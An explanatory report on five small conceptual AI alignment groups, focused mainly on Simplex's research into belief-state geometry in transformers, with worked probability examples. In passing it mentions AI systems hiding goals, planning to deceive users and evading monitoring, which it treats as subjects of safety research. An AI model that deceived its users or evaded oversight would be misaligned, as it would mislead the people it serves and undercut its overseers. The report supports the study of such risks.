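# Small conceptual and interdisciplinary AI alignment research groups

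## What these groups are and what sets them apart

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems whose goals and behaviour match what people want from them. Most alignment researchers train, test and study the inner workings of language models that companies already sell. A few small groups start instead from physics, mathematics, biology or the social sciences, and try first to say what an intelligent agent is, what goes on inside one, or what it would mean for one to share human values. This report covers five of them: Simplex, PIBBSS (which now calls itself Principles of Intelligence), the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague (ACS), Orthogonal and CORAL. Conceptual research is work that tries to define or prove what alignment requires, rather than test and train current models. A conceptual research programme is called a heterodox agenda if it also rests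 on assumptions that most funders and laboratories do not share.

| Group | Founded | Founders | Size | Borrows from | Central question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 2024, San Francisco Bay Area | Paul Riechers, Adam Shai | "small team" | Physics of information, computational neuroscience | How do neural networks organise information internally, and how does that structure produce behaviour? |
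| PIBBSS / Principles of Intelligence | Fellowship since 2022; London, and Cape Town from late 2026 | Nora Ammann and others | About 20 fellows per cohort | Ecology, neuroscience, economics, law, philosophy | What can the study of intelligent behaviour in nature and society teach about AI? |
| ACS | 2022, Prague | Jan Kulveit, Tomáš Gavenčiak | 6 named contributors | Complex networks, game theory, ecology | How do agents relate to the smaller agents that make them up? |
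| Orthogonal | 2023, Europe | Tamsin Leake | 2 named researchers | Agent foundations, mathematical logic | Which goal, written wholly in mathematics, would be safe for an AI to pursue? |
| CORAL | – | Vanessa Kosoy (lead) | – | Computational learning theory | How can an agent much smaller than its world learn to act well in it? |

The sizes do not all measure the same thing. The group's page at Charles University, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, lists six people at ACS as contributing to the research. Leake, who also publishes as carado, credited Orthogonal's main mathematical work to herself and one colleague, Julia Persson. PIBBSS mostly hosts other people's research. It brings about twenty fellows at a time into a three-month programme and pairs each with a mentor, and Principles of Intelligence counts 73 alumni. Simplex described itself as a "small team" on an earlier version of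 its site and has since advertised jobs in London as well as California.

The groups also differ in their institutional backing. ACS belongs to the Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute whose experts work in fields from statistical physics to phenomenology. Kulveit and colleagues (2022) explained in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* that a non-profit runs alongside ACS so that the group can pay competitive salaries. Simplex is supported by the Astera Institute, a private funder of science. In *AI Safety*, Astera describes Simplex as its largest effort to make AI safer by understanding intelligence.

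The oldest influence on these groups is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, how it should reason and how one can specify its goals. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) includes under this heading decision theory, bounded rationality (reasoning well with limited computing power) and embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world it is part of). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley kept this research going for years. In *Orthogonal*, the announcement that launched her group, Leake acknowledged this influence and said that she largely shared MIRI's model of the risk. CORAL also grew out of this tradition. A second influence began in about 2021, when people already in the field set out to recruit scientists who studied intelligent behaviour elsewhere. PIBBSS took its first fellows in 2022. Kulveit, who holds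 a doctorate in physics according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*, announced ACS the same year. Timaeus, which is not one of these five groups, followed in 2023. It applies a branch of mathematical statistics to neural networks, and its founders planned to spend part of their time bringing scientists into alignment. Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Shai, a neuroscientist, started Simplex in 2024.

### The empirical programmes, and where the line falls

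Most people in technical alignment do one of four kinds of work. Interpretability researchers study a trained model's internals to try to find out what it computes. One current school no longer seeks a complete account. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), it applies lightweight tools to concrete problems, such as detecting a hidden goal. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the model's internal numbers. Another is a steering vector, which researchers add to those numbers to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction.

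Evaluators measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. The same survey's page on *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on capabilities in general, 13 on acting alone over long tasks and 6 on knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. The non-profit METR also studies how well AI systems can evade monitoring, according to its *Careers* page. Researchers on training methods try to change the model. In a common procedure, people or another model rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones that rated well. To oversee models already in use, developers run filters and monitoring models over what the system reads, writes and does, and they stop or review whatever looks dangerous.

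All four need a model to work on, and the case for conceptual research starts from that limitation. Sequent, a large non-profit that set out in 2026 to combine theory with experiment, argues that the empirical programmes at AI laboratories are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superhuman system is trained, that things will go well. Kulveit raised a different objection in the discussion under the ACS announcement. He argued that nobody yet really knows what the goal of AI alignment is, and that researchers who study only the boundary between a developer and a single AI rely on an informal and rather simplistic idea of what aligning it means.

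Empirical work gets faster feedback than conceptual work. If a probe misses a deception that researchers planted, they find out immediately, whereas a definition of agency can be wrong for ten years before anybody notices. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability promote it for its immediate, measurable results. This is an advantage only to the extent that lessons from today's models carry over to much more capable ones, which no test on today's models can establish. Conceptual researchers, for their part, risk proving theorems about ideal agents that describe nothing anyone will ever build.

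The distinction is one of degree. Simplex starts from a theory of prediction and then trains networks to test it. One network on its site has 42 adjustable numbers and trains in the visitor's browser, but Astera says the group is now scaling its methods up to frontier systems. In 2022, ACS advertised for people interested in "conceptual work on agency". Today its university page lists the direct study of advanced AI systems alongside theory, and the group runs experiments on language models. Principles of Intelligence has moved even further toward mainstream alignment research. Early in 2026 it was hiring engineers for its own interpretability division, to find better ways of reverse-engineering current systems in time for a machine-learning conference. Orthogonal and CORAL are at the other extreme and work mainly in mathematics.

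Conceptual research also uses experiments, but the theory comes first. Riechers and Shai worked out from theory what pattern a network's internal numbers should form before looking for it, and they write that they "anticipated and found" it. Evaluators more often measure first and leave others to explain the result.

The five also have different views of the danger. Leake wants an alignment method that would work for a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and carado has argued that which engineering problem people solve first will determine almost everything the future contains. Kulveit expects power to stay spread over many AI systems, companies and states, with none able to overpower the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected in a comment on the ACS announcement that making one very capable AI safe is vastly harder than every other problem the group described,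 and different in kind. Kulveit answered that Yudkowsky thinks in terms of sudden jumps, while the real world mostly changes continuously. Yudkowsky's view, if right, would make much of ACS's research irrelevant, while Kulveit's would mean that a perfect goal for one all-powerful machine may never be needed.

### How many people do this work

Every count of the field involves a lot of guessing. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which covers the whole field, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. For the technical figure, the analyst listed 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn entries and published work, and then settled on a number by intuition.

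One reader pointed out that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a similar margin, in which case the true number could be 50% higher or even double. The analyst attributed the rise partly to newly added organisations and partly to a cruder model, which assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff every year since it was founded. Another reader noticed that one organisation was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The count also tends to miss employees of large companies who work on safety only part of the time. Six hundred is therefore a rough figure, and probably too low.

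Staff estimates for conceptual work are cruder. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), compiled with about two hours' work per entry, gives a broad range for each research agenda. It lists Simplex under *Representation structure and geometry*, which it estimates at 10 to 50 full-time equivalents, including unrelated researchers such as Martin Wattenberg and the Insight + Interaction Lab. That is between 2 and 8 per cent of the field's total of 600. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) puts more than 100 people in evaluations alone. The five groups together probably have a few dozen people at any one time, a large share of them PIBBSS fellows who leave after three months.

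### Terms from machine learning and probability

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It processes text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train it mainly by next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a stretch of text, and the training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that did follow more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If the text is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", a model that assigns "mat" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that assigns it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

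Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another step transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers a network computes for a particular input are its activations. The weights are fixed after training, so researchers have to look at the activations to learn how a model represents a given text.

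Agent foundations adds the utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. An agent that cannot be sure what its actions will bring about picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over outcomes *o*. An action with a 0.3 chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, scores 3 and loses to a certain 4. The formula is the easy part. Orthogonal's work is an attempt to write down a U that an AI could safely pursue, while Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a human being has just one, since people consist of parts that want different things.

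The probabilities in such a formula have to come from somewhere, and the standard answer is Bayesian updating. An observer starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence arrives. After an observation *E*, the probability of a hypothesis *H* becomes

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Suppose a hidden machine prints letters. It is either machine A, which prints X nine times in ten and Y otherwise, or machine B, which prints X three times in ten and Y otherwise. Each has a prior probability of 0.5. After the machine prints an X, A has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B has a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of A rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A second X raises it to 0.9. If a Y follows, it drops to about 0.56, because B is seven times as likely as A to print a Y. The prior matters a great deal when there is little evidence. An observer who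 started with a probability of 0.01 for A would reach only about 0.03 after the first X.

The calculation assumes that one of the observer's hypotheses is true. This assumption is harmless in the case of two machines, but not for an agent whose hypotheses would have to describe a whole world larger than itself. CORAL's research starts from that problem.

Simplex starts from a different feature of the same example, which is that the best forecast of the next letter depends on how probable each machine is. After the first X, the probability that the next letter is also X is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Keeping track of which machine is printing therefore helps a network predict the next letter as well as possible, even though training scores only its predictions of the letters.

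## Simplex: predicting the shape of a network's beliefs

In the example of the two letter-printing machines, the same machine printed every letter, so an observer who saw enough letters could work out which machine it was. Simplex's founding result concerns a harder case, in which the source's hidden state keeps changing. The source is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to keep estimating which state the process is in. This estimate, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the symbols seen so far, is called a belief state.

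For *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes. They calculated which belief states an ideal observer would pass through, then found those states in the networks' activations, in the predicted geometric arrangement. Riechers was one of the five authors, and Shai did much of the work as a PIBBSS affiliate.

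The theory they used is computational mechanics, the branch of physics that studies the structure needed to predict a random process as well as possible. As Riechers explained to the podcaster Daniel Filan (*Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, 2024), it grew out of chaos theory, which had shown physicists that even with exact equations of motion, they could make useful forecasts only so far ahead. Its name distinguishes it from statistical mechanics, which describes how random a system is but explains less about how the system's past shapes its future.

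Computational mechanics groups together histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. An ideal predictor can forget which history in a group happened, but it has to distinguish histories whose predictions differ at any point in the future, however distant. As a result, predicting a process usually takes more machinery than generating it. Riechers compared the two tasks to a fox and a mouse. The mouse may move by a very simple rule, but being able to imitate the mouse isn't enough for the fox to catch it, because the fox has to infer the mouse's next move from what it has seen.

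### Updating a belief by hand

Write the belief state as a row of numbers η, one for each hidden state. Each symbol *x* has a matrix T(*x*). The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. When the observer sees *x*, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(*x*) / (ηT(*x*)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is simply the sum of the numbers above it. This is Bayesian updating in matrix form, except that the multiplication also passes each state's weight on to the states the process may have moved to. The denominator is the probability that the observer had given the symbol beforehand.

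The main process in the experiments, Mess3, has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. It has two parameters, and Shai's first post about the result, from April 2024, gives their values as *x* = 0.05 and α = 0.85. At each step the process stays where it is with probability 0.9, or moves to one of the other two states with probability 0.05 each. It then prints a letter that depends on the state it has arrived in. State 1 prints A with probability 0.85 and B or C with probability 0.075 each; state 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives the matrix for A that Shai and colleagues list in their paper:

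| T(A) | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The top left entry, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.85. The matrices for B and C contain the same numbers with the states in different roles.

Suppose the observer starts with no idea which state the process is in, so that η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the first letter is A. Multiplying η by T(A) adds up each column and divides by three, which gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). Dividing these numbers by their sum, 0.333, gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

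The second letter is B. Before it appears, the process may have moved, so the observer's probabilities for the three states become 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375. State 1 prints B with probability 0.075, state 2 with probability 0.85 and state 3 with probability 0.075, so the weights are 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Their sum is 0.163, and the new belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). A single B has been enough to make state 2 the favourite, but the earlier A still counts, and state 1 is nearly seven times as probable as state 3. A third letter, C, produces another reversal:

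| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability of the latest letter beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.333 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.163 |
| ABC | 0.178 | 0.280 | 0.542 | 0.148 |

The order of the letters matters. BA leaves the observer at (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), which swaps the first two probabilities from AB. The observer never becomes certain of the state, because the process may always have changed state at the last step. The probability of state 1 is 0.975 after AA and 0.988 after AAA, and it levels off at about 0.989 with further As.

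### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. Every history of letters has its own point, and the update rule for each letter moves any point to a new one.

The rule for A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region near the corner for state 1. Even an observer who had been sure of state 2 gives state 1 a probability of 0.374 after seeing an A. The rules for B and C do the same near the other two corners. So after the first letter, at least one state always has a probability of 0.374 or more, which leaves a small hole in the middle of the picture where all three probabilities would be lower.

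With the next letter, the same rules apply to a picture that already has this hole. Each rule produces a shrunken, slightly bent copy of the picture near its own corner, hole included, so three smaller holes now surround the large one. Another letter adds nine even smaller holes. Repeating this forever produces a fractal, a shape in which similar patterns recur at smaller and smaller scales. The number of histories triples with every letter, reaching 59,049 after ten letters.

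Riechers gave Filan a way to tell in advance whether a hidden Markov model will produce a fractal. If the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state, an observer's beliefs eventually settle on a finite number of points and there is no fractal. In Mess3, the state and symbol leave the next state uncertain, because when the process prints an A from state 1, it has usually stayed there but may have moved. Each step can therefore add new uncertainty, and a process like this generally has infinitely many belief states, even if it has only three states of its own. Shai, who had spent a decade in neuroscience, said that he and his colleagues there used to treat inference as an afterthought once they had a model that could generate the data.

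### Looking for the triangle in a transformer

The network was tiny by current standards, with four layers of one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers per token, and a context of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues trained it on next-token prediction for a million epochs, generating 64 new sequences for each batch. The network received only strings of A, B and C, without the hidden states, the matrices or the beliefs.

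After training, they fed the network every possible sequence and recorded the residual stream at every position. They also calculated the ideal observer's belief for each input from the matrices. Then they used ordinary linear regression to look for a matrix *W* and a constant vector *c* such that

*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*,

where *a* is the vector of 64 activations and *b* is the vector of three probabilities. The regression picks the *W* and *c* with the smallest average squared error. A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points, but it cannot cut holes in one. If the activations for AB and BA lay in the same place, no choice of *W* could separate them.

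The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the activations formed the predicted fractal, though the finest detail was blurred. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so each probability was typically off by at most about 0.02. In *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure, And Why Would That Matter For Interpretability?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell described the fractal as "very noisily embedded" in the activations. Wentworth, who had at first misunderstood the result, still came to think it even more interesting than the picture suggested.

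A regression that combines 64 numbers might find almost any shape, so Shai and colleagues ran three controls. First, they repeated the analysis at several points during training. The fractal lacked detail early on and sharpened as the network's predictions improved, so it did not come from the architecture or the random starting weights. Second, they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, where the error was about the same. Third, they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point. If the regression could force any cloud of activations into a given shape, it would have reproduced the fractal here too. Instead, it placed every input at the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations carry no information about the target.

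The second control tests the linear map rather than the network. Ten letters allow so few sequences that the network was probably trained on most of them, many repeatedly. The result therefore shows how the network organises familiar sequences, but not whether it would handle unfamiliar ones in the same way.

### Information beyond the next symbol

Mess3 has a weakness as a test of the theory, because an observer's belief can be calculated from its forecasts of the next letter. The observer's probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659η₁, where η₁ is its probability of state 1, and similar formulas hold for B and C. A network that stored only accurate forecasts of the next letter would therefore already contain all the information needed to draw the fractal. The theory makes the stronger claim that a good predictor also keeps distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol.

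Shai and colleagues illustrate such distinctions with a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Two observers of this process can make the same forecast for the next bit while holding different beliefs. One joins at an unknown point and sees 01. The next bit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the bit after that is certainly 0. The other also joins at an unknown point but sees 10. Either the 0 was the random bit and the next bit is 0, or the 1 was the random bit and the next bit is 1. These cases are equally likely, so this observer also gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities for the next bit, but gives the bit after that only a one in four chance of being 0.

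Training scores a network only on its next-token predictions, but keeping the difference still helps because it will affect a later prediction, which training also scores. Recurrent networks carry a single internal state from one token to the next and cannot recover information that the state loses. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001 that such a network predicts the next token as well as possible only if its state holds everything in the past that is relevant to the entire future. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the proof does not carry over directly. Shai and colleagues offer the corresponding claim for transformers as a hypothesis, which their results support.

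To test it, they trained a transformer on a process called RRXOR (random, random, XOR), which generates two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. Five states are enough to generate it. An observer who starts without knowing the current state can pass through 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. In RRXOR the current state and the next bit always determine the next state, so these beliefs form a finite pattern in four dimensions rather than a fractal.

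The regression failed on each layer taken alone, including the last. The pattern appeared when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. They then measured the distances between pairs of recovered belief states. The true distances between belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in the recovered distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit forecasts explained only 31 per cent.

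The first of these figures provides most of the evidence. The regression was fitted to the beliefs, so once it succeeded, its output could resemble the forecasts only as much as the beliefs do. The low second figure mainly confirms that RRXOR separates beliefs from forecasts, which Mess3 does not. The regression also had an easier task than before, because joining the layers gave it several times as many numbers to combine, and ten binary symbols allow only about two thousand different inputs, some of which RRXOR never produces. The shuffled control that Shai and colleagues describe is for Mess3, but it would have been even more useful here. In a later review of his original post, Shai wrote that he regretted leaving out RRXOR, which tests more directly for information beyond the next token. He added that a team at Simplex was working on sharper tests of that distinction.

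### What the theory fixed in advance, and what it left open

The matrices of Mess3 and the update rule completely determine the fractal, without reference to a neural network. Sarah Marzen, one of the authors, had published Mess3 with Crutchfield in a physics journal in 2017. The group chose Mess3 because its beliefs form a shape so intricate that a match would be hard to attribute to chance. The prediction would have failed if the shuffled regression had worked as well as the real one, or if the activations had formed three plain clusters, one for each letter.

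The theory was less specific about where in the network the beliefs would be and in what form. Filan asked why a linear map was enough to find them, and Shai replied that he had no good explanation. Computational mechanics implies that a perfect predictor distinguishes these beliefs, but the network could have encoded them nonlinearly, so that no linear map would recover them. Rick Goldstein, a participant in a June 2024 hackathon, chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement is therefore a result of training that the theory does not explain.

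The spread of RRXOR's beliefs over several layers was also a surprise. Shai said they had not been looking for it and saw only in hindsight that the theory could explain it. The last layer only has to predict the next bit, and no later attention step can use anything else stored there, so the network can drop the other distinctions by that point. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the observation, so it supports the theory less than the fractal does. Riechers said he did not understand why a network would discard the information at all.

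Finding a belief in the activations does not show that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of a mechanism that carries out the Bayesian update. To get that evidence, they would have to change the activations to encode a different belief and check whether the network's predictions changed to match.

The larger limitation is that the data came from small, fully known processes. They had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. In principle, any source of text can be described as a hidden Markov model, possibly with infinitely many states, but nobody can write down the matrices for English. Without them, researchers can't calculate the ideal observer's beliefs and so have nothing to regress the activations on. Shai and colleagues also infer that a network needs about as many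 dimensions in its residual stream as the simplest generator of its data has states. Ordinary language would require far more dimensions than any real model has, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs, and the 2024 theory did not explain how. The experiments also used only single sources whose statistics stay the same over time, whereas a language model learns from many sources at once. Simplex has worked on several of these problems in later papers.

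Board games suggest how the theory might extend. In Othello both players see the whole board, and the position determines which moves may follow, so a perfect predictor's belief state is the position. Other researchers had already found the position in the activations of a transformer trained only on lists of moves, and had taken it as evidence that the network had a model of the game. Shai and colleagues point out that one would expect this from their theory, but they also note that a full set of beliefs about any realistic game would not fit into the residual stream without compression. The Othello result is encouraging for the theory, although this is again an explanation after the fact.

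### The case for safety, and a reader's doubt

At first, neither founder expected computational mechanics to be useful for transformers. They knew it as a theory of systems that change over time, whereas a transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who became a co-author, kept arguing for using it. Riechers eventually agreed that they should study how the activations change from one token to the next. He had been about to take a post in Spain that would have led to tenure, but he gave it up because he thought the research might help with a danger he was already worried about.

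The founders argue that their research matters because people poorly understand the systems they are trying to make safe. Riechers told Filan that researchers exchange estimates of the probability of catastrophe without agreeing on the possible outcomes or the mechanisms that would lead to them. A better theory could suggest new ways to intervene. It could also show that a particular course of development would end badly no matter what anyone did, which would be just as useful to know.

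One of the more practical examples Shai gave was testing sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that many interpretability researchers use to break a model's activations down into a large number of simpler components, or features. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so they can't reliably tell whether an autoencoder has found the right ones. In a network trained on Mess3, however, they know exactly what a perfect predictor has to keep track of and can check the autoencoder's output against it. Shai and colleagues do not claim that features and belief states are the same thing, since a belief may involve several features, each of which may appear in many beliefs. But knowing the right answer, even for a toy problem, would let them study how the two are related.

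Shai hoped to treat capabilities in the same way. Suppose two processes have identical hidden structure, but one prints As and Bs and the other prints Xs and Ys. A network could learn to predict each of them perfectly without connecting the two, or it could learn the shared structure once. If it learned the shared structure, it should still predict well when an experimenter mixes the two alphabets in a way that never occurred in training. Shai also expected the two belief patterns to line up in that network's internal geometry, and possibly to lie in separate directions in a network that hadn't connected the processes. If this approach worked for larger models, researchers could use a model's internals to judge how it would behave in untested situations, which matters for safety because evaluators can test only a small part of the situations a model will encounter in use.

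The theory is also attractive because it describes prediction rather than transformers specifically. Much interpretability research describes parts of one architecture and may lose its value when developers switch to another. Keenan Pepper, another participant in the 2024 hackathon, found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks, which is some evidence that the result applies beyond transformers.

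Filan raised the difficulty that the theory describes an observer who watches a process without affecting it, while the AI systems that worry people act on the world and change what they then observe. Riechers answered that computational mechanics has a version for systems with both inputs and outputs, but called the work preliminary and said that Simplex did not have the capacity to pursue it. So even if the programme as it stood had succeeded completely, it would have explained a model's predictions but not its goals, and an overseer would want to know both. Understanding the predictions would still help in working out the goals, since a system that plans to deceive its users has to predict how they will react.

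Shai has called the research programme "a bet", in that it could fail to be useful at scale. A reader commenting on *Simplex Progress Report—July 2025* asked the founders how likely they thought their research was to speed up AI progress in general. The reader argued that work on belief geometry is so basic that it might eventually do more for capabilities than for safety.

Some of what Simplex has written supports the worry. Shai and colleagues hope to calculate the lowest loss that a network can reach with a residual stream of a given size, which would be useful to a company deciding how large a model to build. In their conclusion, they also write that a lack of understanding makes it difficult to improve models, as well as to interpret and trust them. When the conference asked about the wider effects of their research, they answered that the question didn't apply because the work was too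 theoretical and the models too much like toys. That was a fair answer for experiments with three letters, but the work was also too far from real systems to help anyone oversee them.

If the theory does scale, both uses will probably become possible at about the same time. The founders argue that understanding leads to better decisions, but we can't tell from this whose decisions would improve most. In Simplex's favor, developers have made rapid progress for years without such a theory, mostly by adding data and computing power, whereas people who want to check what a model believes have far fewer alternatives. The reader's question is therefore hard to answer from the 2024 result alone. The answer depends a good deal on whether the method works on language models and who applies it first.

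## Simplex: from toy data to language models

The 2024 experiment did not explain how a transformer could calculate a belief state. In Bayesian updating, the observer calculates each belief from the one before. A single transformer layer can't do this because it processes every position at once, and an attention head can only fetch something from each earlier letter and add up the results. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how that restriction changes the fractal, then looked for the altered shape in trained networks. The paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Filan, who had interviewed Simplex's founders for his podcast, was one of its four authors.

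### Adding up letters instead of updating a belief

An attention head adds to the vector at position *d* the sum Σ *A*(*d*, *s*) · *v*(*s*) over positions *s* up to *d*. The vector *v*(*s*) depends only on what is stored at position *s*, and the weight *A*(*d*, *s*) is never negative. A head in the first layer therefore has to treat each letter separately. Piotrowski and colleagues wrote down the belief that an observer with this handicap would form:

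P(*S*) + Σ [P(*S* | *z*ₛ) − P(*S*)],

where *S* is the current hidden state and *z*ₛ is the letter at position *s*. Each bracket is the correction that an observer would make after seeing that one letter and nothing else.

The difference shows up quickly in numbers. Take Mess3, the three-state process from the first experiment, with a probability of 0.7 of staying in the same state and 0.6 of printing that state's own letter. If the latest letter is A, the probability of state 1 rises from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An A one place further back counts for 0.55 times as much, and an A two places back for 0.55² times as much, because the process may have moved in the meantime. This factor is 1 − 3*x*, where *x* is the probability of moving to a particular other state, here 0.15. It is an eigenvalue of the matrix that governs the hidden states. For a run of As, the two methods give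 state 1 these probabilities:

| Letters so far | Full Bayesian update | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAA | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| an endless run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |

After two As, a Bayesian observer already expects a third and learns little from it, but the sum still counts it in full. With the settings of the first experiment, where each letter is much more informative, the sum for AA would be 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. The sums for all possible histories still form a fractal when plotted, but its shape differs visibly from that of the true beliefs.

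Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream just after attention and again after the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Unlike the regression in the first experiment, this method uses no information about beliefs, so it cannot be fitted to the expected answer. The activations formed the fractal of sums before the MLP and the fractal of true beliefs after it. Inside the attention head, the vectors for the three letters pointed to the corners of a triangle, and the attention weights shrank with distance at close to the predicted rate, almost regardless of which letters were involved.

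The most convincing test was a case where a single head should fail. If *x* is more than a third, the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative. At *x* = 0.5, for instance, the process never stays where it is, so an A now counts against state 1 at the next step and slightly in its favour at the step after that. One head cannot produce these alternating signs, because its attention weights cannot be negative, but two heads with opposite effects can. In this range, single-head networks learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well, and adding a second head fixed both problems. The theory had correctly predicted how many heads a network would need from the statistics of its training data.

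The account is still incomplete. The match before the MLP is best when a state prints its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. It gets gradually worse outside that range, and the first experiment used 0.85. The vectors for letters in the first two positions also pointed the opposite way from the prediction, and the researchers do not know why. The most important gap concerns the MLP, because they describe its contribution only as a smooth warping of one fractal into the other. They can explain how attention gathers the evidence, but not how the network turns a sum of corrections into a proper belief.

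### Many sources and 29 coins

A language model learns from novels, forum posts and computer code, and any one document usually comes from just one of these. Physicists call such data non-ergodic, meaning that even a very long sample from one source does not have the statistics of the whole collection. To predict well, a model must infer both which source the text comes from and what hidden state that source is in.

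Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, used this to explain in-context learning, in which a trained model gets better at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. At each position in a text, the lowest average loss any model can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the next token, given the tokens before it. If the statistics of the data do not drift over time, more context can only reduce that uncertainty or leave it unchanged. Training pushes the loss towards this minimum at every position, so they argue that a well-trained model's predictions must improve with more context wherever the earlier text is informative.

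One of their toy datasets mixes two sources that produce filler words and an occasional name, which is always Mr. Wonka in one source and Mr. Dursley in the other. A trained network is uncertain which surname follows the first "Mr." but predicts the second confidently. Other researchers had already discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In this dataset, such a head is enough to tell the sources apart. The loss also showed a bump during training that earlier work had linked to the formation of induction heads. But recurrent networks, which have no attention, showed a similar transition and reached almost the same loss as transformers at every position. They must therefore identify the source in some other way, which Riechers and colleagues left for later work to determine.

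The two names identify their source immediately, but identifying a coin takes longer. Suppose a bag holds 29 coins, and the *n*th lands heads with probability *n*/30, so the biases run from 1/30 to 29/30 and the fifteenth coin is fair. (Simplex's summary of the paper mistakenly gives the lowest bias as 1/29.) For each training sequence, someone draws a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. The network receives only the sequence of heads and tails.

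Before the first flip, the biases balance out, so the best forecast is 0.5 and the loss is one bit, the same as if the network had recognised that the coin was fair. After the coin lands heads, coins biased towards heads become more probable, and the forecast for another head rises to 0.656, which is the sum of the squared biases divided by the sum of the biases. This inference is correct given the bag, but wrong for this coin, which is fair. The next flip is equally likely to be heads, with a loss of 0.61 bits, or tails, with a loss of 1.54 bits, so seeing the first flip has raised the average loss from one bit to 1.073 bits.

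The average loss on the fair coin rises to 1.092 bits after two flips and 1.094 after three. It then falls to 1.089 after four and about 1.03 after twenty, and keeps falling towards one bit as the flips continue without long runs of heads or tails. The transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained followed the calculated curves. With more coins in the bag, the early rise is larger and the later fall is slower.

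The loss averaged over all the coins never rises. The fair coin does worse at first because the same inference helps with the biased coins, which are far more common. Performance on one task therefore depends on every other task in the training data, which outsiders testing a commercial model seldom get to see. When there are very many coins, the average avoidable loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so doubling the number of flips halves it. Language models show similar power laws, but nested grammatical structure can produce these even in text from a single source, so finding one in a language model does not show where it came from.

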